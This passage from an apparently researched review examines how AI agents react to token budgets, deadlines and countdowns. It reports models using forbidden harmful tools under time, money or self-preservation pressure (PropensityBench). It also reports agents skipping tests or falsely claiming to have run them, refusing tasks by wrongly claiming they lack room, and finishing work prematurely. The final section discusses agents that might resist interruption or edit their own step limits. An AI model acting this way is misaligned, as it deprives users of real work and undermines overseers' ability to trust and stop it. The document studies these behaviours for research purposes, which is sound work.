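The same researchers built a fuller harness around the tracker, called BATS. Before searching, the agent sorts the clues in the question into broad and narrow ones. It uses the broad clues, such as a person's profession, to find candidates and the narrow clues to check them. It also keeps a branching checklist that records each step's status (pending, done, partly done or failed) and how many calls it used. Failed steps stay on the list so that the agent doesn't repeat them.

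When the agent proposes an answer, the model runs a separate verification step. It compares the answer with every clue, checks the remaining budget, then accepts the answer, continues on the same path or switches to another. If it rejects the answer, it writes a summary that replaces the earlier record of the work and includes the likely cause of the failure.

Even an accepted answer doesn't end the run. BATS stores it, starts a new attempt with the remaining calls, and stops only when one of the tool budgets runs out. A model then picks the best of the stored answers. The agent can no longer waste its budget by finishing early, because the harness doesn't let its judgment that the work is done end the run. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that stops at the first accepted answer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 100 calls per tool, the scores were:

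| Agent | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.6% | 31.5% | 20.5% |
| With tracker | 14.6% | 32.9% | 21.8% |
| BATS, stopping at the first accepted answer | 18.7% | 39.1% | 23.0% |
| BATS, using the whole budget | 24.6% | 46.0% | 27.0% |

On BrowseComp, removing verification lowered the score of the version that stops early from 18.7% to 15.4%, while removing planning lowered it to 17.0%. Planning mattered more than verification on the Chinese questions. HLE-Search has only 200 questions, which tend to be shorter and contain fewer details to check.

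These agents had equal allowances but spent different amounts. On BrowseComp, the full BATS made about 87 searches and cost $1.10 per question, around 11 times as much as the standard agent. In a fairer comparison on a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, the standard agent made repeated attempts until it had used the same budget, then took a majority vote. BATS still did better at every budget. On the Chinese benchmark, the version that stops early scored 37% for about 23 cents per question, while majority voting cost more than 50 cents for a similar score.

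BATS shows that a harness can use a larger budget to produce better answers. But the harness also adds planning, verification and repeated attempts, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the countdown.

### Why a countdown helped here and did harm elsewhere

The work of Liu and colleagues' agent ended when it ran out of searches, whereas the context count given to Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed only the room left in the window, which compaction could restore. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict with the reports of rushing in Sonnet 4.5 and with Anthropic's advice to hide token counts from Claude Fable 5.

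The two kinds of session also differed in how low the count fell. The standard agent used about 14 of its 100 budgeted searches, so a tracker would have shown about 86 remaining at the end. If the tracked agent behaved at all similarly, it read for most of the session that it had plenty left and should explore broadly. Cognition's trick with the larger context window also worked by making the remaining budget look large. Developers, by contrast, saw the most trouble late in long sessions, when the count was low.

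The guidelines may have helped too. An agent told only that 20% of its budget remains still has to decide whether to verify its answer, save its work or stop. The tracker's prompt recommends a search to verify a critical fact when that much is left. The models also differ. Claude Sonnet 4, which benefited from the tracker, isn't on any of Anthropic's lists of models that receive a context countdown, so it may not have learned in training to associate a falling count with the end of an attempt.

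The experiments don't support a general rule for or against countdowns. Developers have good reason to tell an agent about a limit that the harness will enforce. To test whether the count helps on its own, a researcher could run the same search tasks with only the guidelines, only the count, and both. Another group could receive a count that is deliberately too low. Its real budget would be the same as that of the group with a correct count, so if its agents stopped sooner, the perceived budget would be the cause.

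### Token budgets as instructions

Experiments on single answers usually state a budget once, in the prompt, for example by asking the model to reason in no more than a certain number of tokens. Researchers can then measure whether the model stays within the limit and whether its answers get worse.

In an early study, *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models reasoned at unnecessary length and that including a reasonable token budget in the prompt shortened the reasoning. The size of the reduction depended heavily on the budget they chose, so they built a system that adjusts the budget to the complexity of each problem. This system reduced costs with only a slight loss of performance.

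That finding is a reason not to just ask for the smallest possible answer. A model can't always compress its reasoning to fit the budget. It may overrun, as Lamb and colleagues' larger model often did before training, or it may decline the task or reduce its scope, as Anthropic warned. Average length alone can't distinguish a model that reasons more efficiently from one that gives up on the hard problems.

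The effect also varies with the model and the set-up, and adding a budget to a prompt doesn't always make the model write less. In *Plan and Budget* (2025), a global token budget cut the average output of QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, by 27% without a planning step and by 13% with one. OpenAI's o4-mini used 11% fewer tokens without the planning step but 8% more with it.

Training can make a model keep to a stated length more reliably, as with the control tokens in *BudgetThinker*. But a model rewarded for stopping at that length may do so without understanding what the limit is for. The prompt experiments have the same weakness, because they measure whether a stated number changes the output, not whether the model would use spare budget well or prepare for a cut-off.

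### Limits that the model never sees

A harness can also control how long a model reasons without telling it anything. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, then used a method they called budget forcing to control how long it could think during tests.

To shorten a model's reasoning, a budget-forcing program appends the marker that ends the thinking phase once the reasoning reaches a set number of tokens, and the model then writes its answer (*Continually self-improving AI*, 2026). To prolong the reasoning, the program adds "Wait" when the model tries to finish, and the model continues. Muennighoff and colleagues reported that budget forcing raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 50% to 57%. The two AIME exams that year had 30 problems in total, so the gain is about two more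 correct answers.

The experiment changes the model's real budget but not its perceived budget, because the model receives no count or deadline. It can therefore show whether more thinking produces better answers, but not how a model behaves when it knows that a limit is close. A model that the program cuts off can't have prepared for the cut. Its forced answer may be correct if it had already found the right answer and planned only one more check, but it has to guess if it was halfway through a calculation.

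"Wait" is a brief instruction to continue and gives the model no information about its budget. Liu and colleagues adapted the method by adding a reason to continue. When a search agent proposed an answer, they told the agent that it still had tool budget and should explore other sources before concluding. They repeated this until the agent had declined to use any tools five times in a row. The message improved the standard agent until using more of the budget brought no further gain, while the agent with the tracker kept improving past that point. A general statement that budget remained therefore helped, but less than running figures with advice on how to use it.

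Making a model work longer helps only if it can use the extra time well, and the model that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained under a tight cap could not. Later systems often combine longer reasoning with several attempts. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the s1.1 models combine budget forcing with methods such as majority voting.

*BOSS* (2026) manages a hard token budget entirely through a program outside the model. The budget covers everything the model reads and writes across all the calls for one problem. Suppose the budget is 10,000 tokens, earlier calls have used 7,000, and the next prompt contains 1,000. The program then caps the new output at 2,000, so the total can't exceed the budget whatever the model does. After each call, the program can return the current answer, generate another candidate or spend the rest of the budget comparing the candidates it has.

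The cap guarantees that the model stays within its budget, even if the model doesn't know the limit. But a call may end before the model has stated an answer, and *BOSS* counts a response with no readable answer as wrong. Telling the model about the cap might prevent some of those failures, but it could also make the model rush in calls that would have finished anyway.

### Whether models track elapsed time

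A deadline in minutes is harder for a model to follow than a limit on tokens. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models may judge time by the amount of text. This can work while a model writes at a constant speed, because the time it takes is the number of tokens multiplied by the seconds per token. It fails for the time between messages, because the model receives only the text, and a user may paste a long document in a second or spend ten minutes on a single line.

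To test the idea, the researchers showed six open-weight models 300 pairs of chatbot responses and asked which response had taken longer to generate. In the basic version, the prompt stated that the same chatbot had written both at the same speed, so the longer response was the right choice. Other versions added token counts or timestamps. In the hardest versions, the timestamps showed that the longer response had taken less time, so the shorter response was the right choice.

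| Model | Text only | With token counts | Timestamps contradict length | Contradictory timestamps and token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 99.4% | 47.7% | 16.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.8% | 92.7% | 26.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.3% | 99.9% | 74.0% | 40.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.8% | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 87.9% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 94.3% |
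| QwQ-32B | 91.5% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the small models' scores of 16.3% and 12.9% show that they relied on the length of the text even though the prompt contained the real times. The two reasoning models (bottom rows) almost always used the timestamps.

This matters for agents that receive a correct figure in a very long session, because a weaker model may rely more on the transcript's length than on the figure, particularly if the prompt also draws attention to token counts. Stronger reasoning seems to reduce the problem. However, the models only had to compare two finished responses, and a model can tell which of two texts is longer without being able to tell how many minutes have passed or remain.

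### Answers in a hurry

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to 2,017 questions, with a request for a quick answer. On average, the models wrote 10.6% less on common-sense questions, 8.4% less on school mathematics and 5.5% less on graduate-level science.

The shorter answers were about as accurate as the normal ones on the two easier sets. On the science questions, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 52.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B and from 59.5% to 62.4% for QwQ-32B. The researchers suggest that urgency might lead a model to reason more directly and explore fewer dead ends. These gains are modest for a set of about 200 questions, but the results rule out a large general loss of accuracy from this kind of mild urgency.

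The prompt tells the model to be quick and adds some emotional pressure, but it gives no budget or deadline that the model could track. "Quick" often means "brief" in ordinary speech, so a model could shorten its answer without any representation of time. The test also gives the model little to skip. A model that leaves out a step in a short mathematics problem may still get the right answer, whereas a coding agent that leaves out the tests may miss a serious fault.

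In the third experiment, four of the models faced a real countdown. They had to find a hidden bomb on an eight-by-eight grid before it went off. At each step, the model received a map, the walls, a signal with the bomb's distance and direction, and the number of seconds left. It then explained its reasoning and moved one square. Every 500 tokens of reasoning used up five seconds, so a model that reasoned at length had fewer moves.

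For comparison, the models also searched for a treasure with no time limit, and their reasoning per step stayed roughly the same length. With the bomb, Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B wrote less as time ran down. Qwen 2.5 72B changed little, since its reasoning was short from the start. The distilled DeepSeek model wrote much less after its first step in every version, including the treasure hunt, so the time limit doesn't explain all of its decrease.

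The treasure hunt used the same kind of grid, which makes it less likely that the models wrote less only because they were closer to the goal. But the researchers changed the story along with the countdown, and a bomb is more alarming than a treasure. The countdown itself is also both information and a source of pressure. A treasure hunt with the same time limit would show how the models respond to the countdown without the bomb.

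None of these tasks has the model report how much time or how many tokens it has left. Liu and colleagues mention that models often underestimate how much they have consumed, which would make them overestimate what remains. Cognition reported the opposite error in Sonnet 4.5, which underestimated how much of its context window was left. Neither source quantifies the errors, and the two concern different models and resources. Researchers could test this directly by hiding the count, asking the agent for an estimate at several points in a long task and comparing each answer with the harness's log.

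*SelfBudgeter* (2025) has a model predict its token budget before it answers. Training rewards the model for choosing a suitable budget and writing an answer of matching length. The model can make its prediction come true by stopping at the right point, so an accurate prediction doesn't show that it can estimate how much it has written when no budget is set.

### Forbidden tools and tight deadlines

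The experiments so far mostly measure how much work a model does and how well it does it. Under pressure, a model might also break a rule to finish. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests this in 979 simulated workplace scenarios about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI systems that copy or spread themselves. In each scenario, the agent could complete its task with either a safe tool or a harmful one. The prompt explicitly forbids the harmful tool and explains the damage it would do.

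The safe tool always fails. The agent gets an error that originates elsewhere in the system, along with a statement that its own request was correct. It can try again, give up for the time being or use the forbidden tool, which is the only way to complete the task. If it doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives a series of 12 messages that apply more and more pressure. Each scenario runs separately with six types of pressure:

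- time, with a deadline that comes closer
- money, such as lost revenue or the risk of bankruptcy
- self-preservation, with threats to restrict or replace the agent
- power, with offers of influence and authority
- scarce resources, such as computing power, memory or tool calls
- weak oversight, with less and less chance that anyone will notice a violation

The time messages mainly apply pressure, and the deadline is only one part of it. At the mildest level, the deadline is more than six months away, a delay would mean losing less than 5% of operations, and someone checks on progress once a month. At the most severe, the agent has less than an hour, a delay would mean losing more than 95% of operations, and the checks come every second. The messages also become more urgent, starting as automated notices and then coming from increasingly senior people, up to executives or board members.

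The table gives the share of scenarios in which selected models used the forbidden tool. The middle column covers all six types of pressure, and the averages include all 12 models in the study.

| Model | No pressure messages | All types of pressure | Time pressure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 15.9% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 16.9% |
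| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 46.4% |

Time pressure was about as effective as the other types of pressure, whose averages ranged from 42.8% for power to 49.0% for money. For o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, time and scarce resources produced the two highest rates of the six types, but only by a few percentage points. The results suggest that models respond to pressure in general rather than specifically to deadlines.

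Nearly all the models also recognized the rule. When asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, they said no in more than 99% of cases on average. Whether a model can state a rule is therefore a poor guide to whether it will follow the rule when it has no other way to finish.

### How much of the rise comes from pressure

The comparison between no pressure and full pressure exaggerates the effect of the messages. A run without pressure has at most 12 turns, while a full run has up to 156, and a run counts as a violation if the agent uses the forbidden tool even once. An agent with a constant 4% chance of breaking the rule during each of the 13 stages, whatever the messages contain, would have a violation rate of 4% after the first stage and 41% by the end. Over a longer run, the agent also sees more evidence that the safe tool will never work.

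The timing of the violations shows that the messages affected at least some models. For GPT-4o, 8.5% of violations came before any pressure and 22.3% came at the first pressure message. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 4.7% and 35.0%. A constant chance of violation wouldn't produce such jumps. These figures combine all six types of pressure, so they don't show the effect of deadlines alone.

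The first message is also the mildest. If so many agents give in at that point, a near deadline is unlikely to be the main cause. The message may signal that someone still wants the task done, and a polite reminder might have the same effect. Sehwag and colleagues could have tested this with a group that received 12 neutral reminders over the same number of turns.

The benchmark also differs from ordinary rushing in that the agent can finish only by breaking the rule, and giving up counts as the safe choice. A rushed agent usually has a legitimate way to do less, such as handing over a partial result. GPT-4o gave up at 52% of the stages and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 5%. As the pressure rose, agents that gave up had shorter exchanges and made fewer attempts with the safe tool. On another task, a developer might call this premature wrap-up.

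### Skipped tests and false reports

Most developers worry about less dramatic shortcuts. An agent that is short of time may skip the tests, or report that it ran them when it didn't. *PropensityBench* counts only the use of a forbidden tool, so an agent that stopped checking its work or made a false report would still get a good score. The search and coding experiments of Liu and colleagues score only the final result, so an agent that admits it found no answer gets the same mark as one that invents an answer.

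A suitable experiment would use coding tasks with a test suite that uses a noticeable part of the budget. All agents would have the same real budget, large enough to run the tests, and all would be told how much remained. One group would be told nothing else, a second would also be told to keep enough for the tests, and a third would instead be warned that a manager is waiting. Researchers would check the harness's log to see whether each agent ran the tests, and its final message to see whether it claimed it had.

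## Experiments that separate budget awareness from decline in long contexts

An agent may do worse late in a session because the input has grown long, not because it is reacting to a limit. Long inputs can impair a language model however much budget it thinks it has left, and in an ordinary session the input grows as the countdown falls. Suppose an agent has used 180,000 of its 200,000 tokens and skips a test. It might be saving the last 20,000, or it might have lost track of an instruction, read 150,000 tokens earlier, to run the tests. A more generous countdown would help in the first case, but in the second the agent needs a shorter context.

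### Decline with no budget in sight

The best-known evidence that long inputs alone worsen model performance is *Context Rot* (2025) by Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications. Chroma tested 18 models on simple tasks that stayed the same while the input grew.

Chroma tested whether a model could find the sentence in a long text that answered a question, such as what writing advice a college classmate had given. It kept the question and the sentence fixed and varied only the amount of surrounding text. Performance fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the sentence was less similar in meaning to the question. Adding a misleading sentence, such as advice from a professor instead of a classmate, lowered performance further.

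Another test had 306 questions about a user's past chats. The full chat history averaged 113,000 tokens, and a version with only the relevant parts averaged 300. Every model did much better on the short version. Letting models reason before answering raised scores on both versions, but scores on the short version were still higher.

The gap was largest for the Claude models, mainly because they declined to answer when they were uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the history didn't contain the dates of two events, although it did. In an agent's transcript this would look a lot like rushing, since the model stops and reports that it can't finish. But Chroma describes no countdown or deadline that could have caused these refusals.

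Chroma also asked models to copy between 25 and 10,000 words exactly. All the models got worse as the text grew, but they failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4 made no attempt in 2.89% of cases, typically on texts of 2,500 words or more, and sometimes gave copyright or an inconsistency in the text as its reason. Other models often kept repeating the same word until they hit the output cap. Long inputs can therefore make a model write too much or stop early, so input length alone doesn't predict early stopping. Chroma doesn't explain the decline, and it tested single answers, not agents.

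### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A long session also contains more of the agent's own errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of those errors from the effect of length. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure must come from a mistake in carrying out the steps.

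If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of no errors is ln(0.5) / ln(p). With p at 0.99, that is 69 steps. Qwen3-32B, the best open-weight model in this test, was almost perfect on the first step but fell below 50% within 15 turns when it answered without reasoning first. Its accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on.

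To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with a completely correct history, smaller models were less accurate than at the start, which shows the effect of length. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell further, although the history was just as long. Length alone barely affected models with more than 200 billion parameters over 100 turns, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy.

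Reasoning removed this effect in the Qwen3 models. With reasoning on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that dropping the old reasoning from the history may have helped. Most current agents reason before they act, so their own errors may affect them less, though a coding agent's earlier mistakes also remain in the files it has edited.

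### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A widely publicized argument shows how hard it is to tell whether a model failed because it anticipated a limit or for some other reason. The Apple paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made steadily harder. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

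Shojaee and colleagues found that models' accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size of puzzle. The models at first reasoned for longer as the puzzles got harder, but near that size they began to reason less, although most were far below their token limits (64,000 for the Claude and DeepSeek models). The drop in reasoning was most pronounced in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers concluded that the models' ability to reason has a limit that more tokens don't remove.

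Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blaming the design of the tests. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate “The Illusion of Thinking” in reasoning models* (2025), Claude Opus did most of the writing, and the first version named "C. Opus" as an author. Kellogg (2025) quotes Lawsen's later explanation that he had intended "obvious satire", and The Decoder reports that he called the paper a joke filled with errors.

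Lawsen's first version assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves at every step of its reasoning, which would fill 64,000 tokens with only six or seven disks. Commenters pointed out that models write the list once, at the end, and Lawsen withdrew the calculation. He had also claimed to use five tokens per move when his formulas used ten. At ten tokens per move, the list takes about 2,600 tokens for eight disks and about 41,000 for 12, and it first exceeds 64,000 at 13 disks. Since accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, the models can't have failed because they ran out of room.

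One correct criticism was that the River Crossing puzzle, in which actors and their agents cross a river by boat, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Apple's researchers now use only River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and have removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They point out that most models already fail at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

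### Did the models anticipate a limit?

In the revised reply, Lawsen argues that models stop because they expect to run out of room, and that they judge their own limits badly. His direct evidence is an output posted on Twitter in which a model stopped partway through a Tower of Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long". The model might have been responding to a perceived limit, but it might equally have avoided a long answer because people usually prefer short ones.

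Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They did this very accurately in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. The program is a textbook exercise, so writing it doesn't show that a model can carry out thousands of moves. When Apple's researchers put the algorithm in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

The position of the first mistake is more informative. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255. A model that stopped to save space would leave a correct but incomplete list. Sinha and colleagues interpret the collapse as a failure to execute a known plan. By their formula, a model must get each move right 99.7% of the time to complete all 255 moves half the time. But execution errors don't explain why the models reasoned less on harder puzzles.

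*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later study of the Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles, mentions another possible explanation for the drop, which is that the models may have implicitly recognized they couldn't solve the puzzle and reduced their effort. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a critique of the Apple paper, also reproduced some of its results. Apple's published prompts don't state a token limit, and neither Apple's researchers nor Lawsen tested whether stating one would change how long the models reasoned. The drop in effort therefore can't show whether the models were anticipating a limit or giving up on a puzzle they couldn't solve.

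### Models that claim to lack room

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, examined the same puzzle more directly. They tested six 2025 models on Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, all of which fit within the models' limits. A panel of language models then flagged any reasoning that described the task as too long or beyond the context window. The researchers call this context anxiety, so they measure it by what a model writes, whereas developers use the term for what an agent does.

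Claims of too little room accompanied 73% of failures by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% of those by DeepSeek-R1, two models that were also in Apple's study. Both refused nearly all of the hardest puzzles. So models do sometimes decline a task for lack of room even when they have enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that developers complained about, made such claims in only 11% of its failures. But an agent that takes shortcuts in a long coding session may never mention its budget, in which case this method would miss it.

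After each answer, the researchers asked the model how many tokens its solution had needed. When they had flagged its reasoning for a claim about remaining room, its estimates were about 24% too high on average. Otherwise, they were 19% too low. A model that overestimates how many tokens it has used will underestimate how many it has left, as Cognition reported Sonnet 4.5 does. But the researchers asked after the attempt, so a difficult attempt may have caused both the high estimate and the claim about room.

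Igbinedion and colleagues compared attempts by the same model at puzzles of the same size and found that flagged attempts were 15 percentage points less accurate. When flagged attempts succeeded, they were about 2,300 tokens longer. The researchers conclude that the worry itself does harm. It could also be a symptom of an attempt that is going badly. That would fit their finding that flagged wrong answers used more tokens than other wrong answers, since a model that quit early for lack of room should use fewer.

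Their training experiment also had mixed results. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, on correct reasoning that contained no such claims, using only puzzles with even numbers of disks. With seven disks, the rate of flagged claims fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, which is one more puzzle out of 30. Most of the failures at that size must have had another cause. With five disks, accuracy rose from 77% to 83%, while a version trained on all correct reasoning, including the flagged examples, scored only 47%. Reasoning that includes claims about a lack of room therefore seems to make poor training data, even when it leads to the right answer.

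### What each explanation predicts

An experimenter has to change one thing at a time to separate the possible causes of poor work late in a session. The table compares three of these causes for an agent that can see a countdown.

| Change | The agent is reacting to its budget | Long input impairs the agent | Earlier errors mislead the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The countdown shows less, with the same content | It wraps up sooner | No change | No change |
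| The harness removes content, but the countdown stays the same | It still rushes | It improves | It improves if the errors are gone |
| The real limit moves, but nothing the agent sees changes | No change until the limit takes effect | No change until the limit takes effect | No change until the limit takes effect |

One control is to change the real limit without telling the agent. If this changes the agent's behavior before the limit takes effect, some other cue must have revealed the change, such as the harness compacting the session earlier.

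An agent without a countdown is harder to diagnose because it may estimate its remaining budget from the length of the session. Removing content shortens the input and also makes the session seem to be at an earlier stage, so performance would be expected to improve whether the cause is budget awareness or decline in long contexts.

Cognition's anecdotal report about the one-million-token window belongs in the first row. Neither long input nor earlier errors would predict that the rushing stopped.

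Context resets can't separate the three explanations because the fresh agent has a short input, a high countdown and no record of earlier errors except what the handoff contains. All three explanations therefore predict that it will do better. Compaction has the same problem to a lesser degree.

### A usage gauge on 2026 models

The most recent relevant study, *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 in NVIDIA's NOOA agent harness, with context budgets from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The main tasks were 90 questions about US government finances that require searching a large set of documents.

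In one setup, the harness summarized the history when the context was 80% full. In the other, the model saw a gauge of how much context it had used and could summarize parts of the history itself. It was told to consider summarizing only at 85%, and it received a warning near the limit. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21% when the harness managed the context and 56% when the model did. A model can therefore do much better work in a setup with a visible gauge, at least when it can act on what the gauge shows.

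With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Opus 5.5 usually responded to the warning by giving its final answer, while the other models usually summarized and carried on. Long input is an unlikely cause, because 64,000 tokens is a small fraction of what recent Claude models can hold. The limit was real, and Opus may sometimes have had enough evidence to answer. But some of its answers were probably premature, because it scored below the harness-managed version at small budgets.

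When the researchers removed the instruction to wait until 85%, some models summarized far sooner than they needed to. With a budget of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 first summarized at 29% of the budget instead of 84%, and Opus, which had almost never summarized, began at 16%. Devoto and colleagues call this context anxiety too, although here the agent shortens its record of the task rather than the task itself. Without the instruction, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about eight points below the harness-managed version at budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, while GPT and Opus showed no comparable change.

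The gauge and the real limit changed together in these experiments, so comparing whole runs can't separate their effects. Comparing the early part of each run could, because only the gauge differs until the smaller limit takes effect. For example, after two agents have read the same 40,000 tokens, the gauge shows 63% for the one with a budget of 64,000 tokens and 8% for the one with 512,000. The timing of the first summary would also help, because a model that summarizes at the same number of tokens under every budget is responding to length, while one that summarizes at the same percentage is responding to the gauge.

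### A crossed experiment

A direct test would vary the content and the displayed budget independently. The following design is the author's proposal, not a published study.

Each run starts at the same point in the same half-finished coding task, with either 40,000 or 160,000 tokens already in the context. The agent is told that 10,000 tokens remain, that 150,000 remain, or nothing about its budget, which makes six groups. The real limit is the same for all groups and high enough, say 400,000 tokens, that it never stops a run.

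Misleading text and earlier errors also harm performance, so the extra 120,000 tokens should be ordinary tool output from the same project, with no mistakes by the agent and nothing that contradicts the task. The researchers should present the displayed number as an allowance for the task, because a model that has information about its window size might disregard a claim that only 10,000 tokens remain after it has used 40,000. They also need a model that doesn't receive an automatic countdown, which would contradict the displayed number and reveal a budget to the groups that should see none.

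The size of the remaining work also matters. An agent that believes it has 10,000 tokens left is right to cut something if the work needs 30,000. If the work needs only 6,000, skipping any of it would be premature wrap-up even by the agent's own estimate. Running both versions would separate reasonable cuts from rushing.

The researchers would measure whether hidden tests pass, which checks the harness's log records, and whether the agent's final report matches that log. The main comparisons are:

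- **10,000 against 150,000 displayed, with the same content.** Fewer checks at 10,000 would show that the displayed budget changes the agent's behavior.
- **40,000 against 160,000 tokens of content, with the same number displayed.** Worse work at 160,000 would point to the length of the input.
- **No number against 150,000 displayed, with 160,000 tokens of content.** If agents with no number run fewer checks, they were probably estimating their budget from the session's length, and the number corrected the estimate. If both groups do equally badly, long input is the likelier cause.

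The low number might also have an effect only when the context is full, perhaps because it is more plausible then. Detecting a fall in completed tasks from 75% to 60% between two groups would take about 150 runs per group, or 900 for the whole experiment.

An agent's final report could help explain why it skipped a test. An agent that skipped the test to save tokens can still report this accurately, while one that has lost track of a long session is more likely to claim that it ran the test or to omit it from the report.

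## What the findings imply for stops imposed from outside

An agent's run can end because its budget runs out or because a person interrupts it. The person may do so because the work has gone wrong, priorities have changed or a newer model is ready to take over. AI safety researchers have long worried that an agent might try to prevent such an interruption. An agent that changes its behavior as a token limit approaches is also anticipating a stop, which raises the question of whether this behavior is connected to resisting interruption.

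### Budget limits and human interruptions

| | Budget limit | Human interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent predict it? | Often to within a few steps, if it has a correct countdown | Usually not, unless the operator announces it |
| Who decides? | Someone sets a number in advance, and software applies it whatever the agent is doing | A person decides during the run, often because of what the agent is doing |
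| Can the agent influence it? | It can make the budget last longer, and sometimes ask for more | It can avoid whatever prompts people to step in, argue with them or, with enough access, block them |
| What becomes of unfinished work? | The user usually still wants it, so a saved draft or a handoff has value | The user may want the agent to hand it over, abandon it or undo it |

The biggest difference between a token limit and an operator's interruption is that the operator may be responding to the agent's conduct. An operator who interrupts an agent while it is deleting files has probably noticed a mistake. Hurrying to finish the current step is often sensible before a token limit, but here it would complete the deletion that the operator wanted to prevent.

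The two kinds of stop can also overlap. An operator can schedule a shutdown for 6 p.m., which is as predictable as any budget limit. In Codex, according to Vaughan, a session that runs out of tokens ends through the same code path as one the user interrupts.

### Three responses to an expected stop

An agent that expects a stop can allocate its effort differently, for example by dropping a check it may not have time to finish. It can prepare by saving its work or writing a handoff note. It can also try to change when the stop comes, for example by editing the file that sets its step limit.

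Most of the reported behavior concerns how agents allocate their remaining budget. Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts, small trained models packed more tool calls into each step when they had fewer steps, and Opus 5.5 often gave its final answer as soon as it received a warning. Sonnet 4.5's notes to itself and Fable 5's offers to hand off are ways of preparing for a stop.

In a few cases, models come closer to changing the stop itself. When Fable 5 suggests a new session, it is in effect asking the user for more context space. In NVIDIA's harness, models that summarized their own history freed space and postponed the context limit, sometimes long before they needed to. But the harness provided the summarizing tool for this purpose, and a user can refuse a new session. No model in either case got around a limit that someone wanted to enforce. The agents that used forbidden tools under time pressure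 broke a rule to meet a deadline but did not try to move it.

This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the experiments seem to have given the agent no way to change its limit. An agent whose only tools are a search engine and a web browser can't raise its own search budget, so its behavior doesn't show whether it would if it could.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how people could repeatedly interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and the robot earns nothing because a person has to shut it down and carry it inside. This lowers the average reward for going outside to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended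 because carrying boxes in is still the more important job.

The robot has only allocated its effort and hasn't interfered with its off switch. It made the same calculation that leads an agent to submit an unchecked draft when a limit might cut off the check. For a budget, this calculation is usually right, because the user wants the work done within the limit. Orseau and Armstrong, however, want the agent to treat human interruptions as external to the task.

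Their framework has three parts. A function I gives the chance that the current situation calls for an interruption, for example 1 if an operator has pressed the stop button and 0 if not. An interruption policy π_INT specifies what the agent does while interrupted, such as standing still. A number θ, which rises toward 1 over time, limits how reliably the agent obeys. After a history h, the agent takes action a with probability

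θ · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h)

where π is the policy that the agent is learning. A designer can make any policy obey interruptions in this way, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out, but the interruptions may still change what the agent learns.

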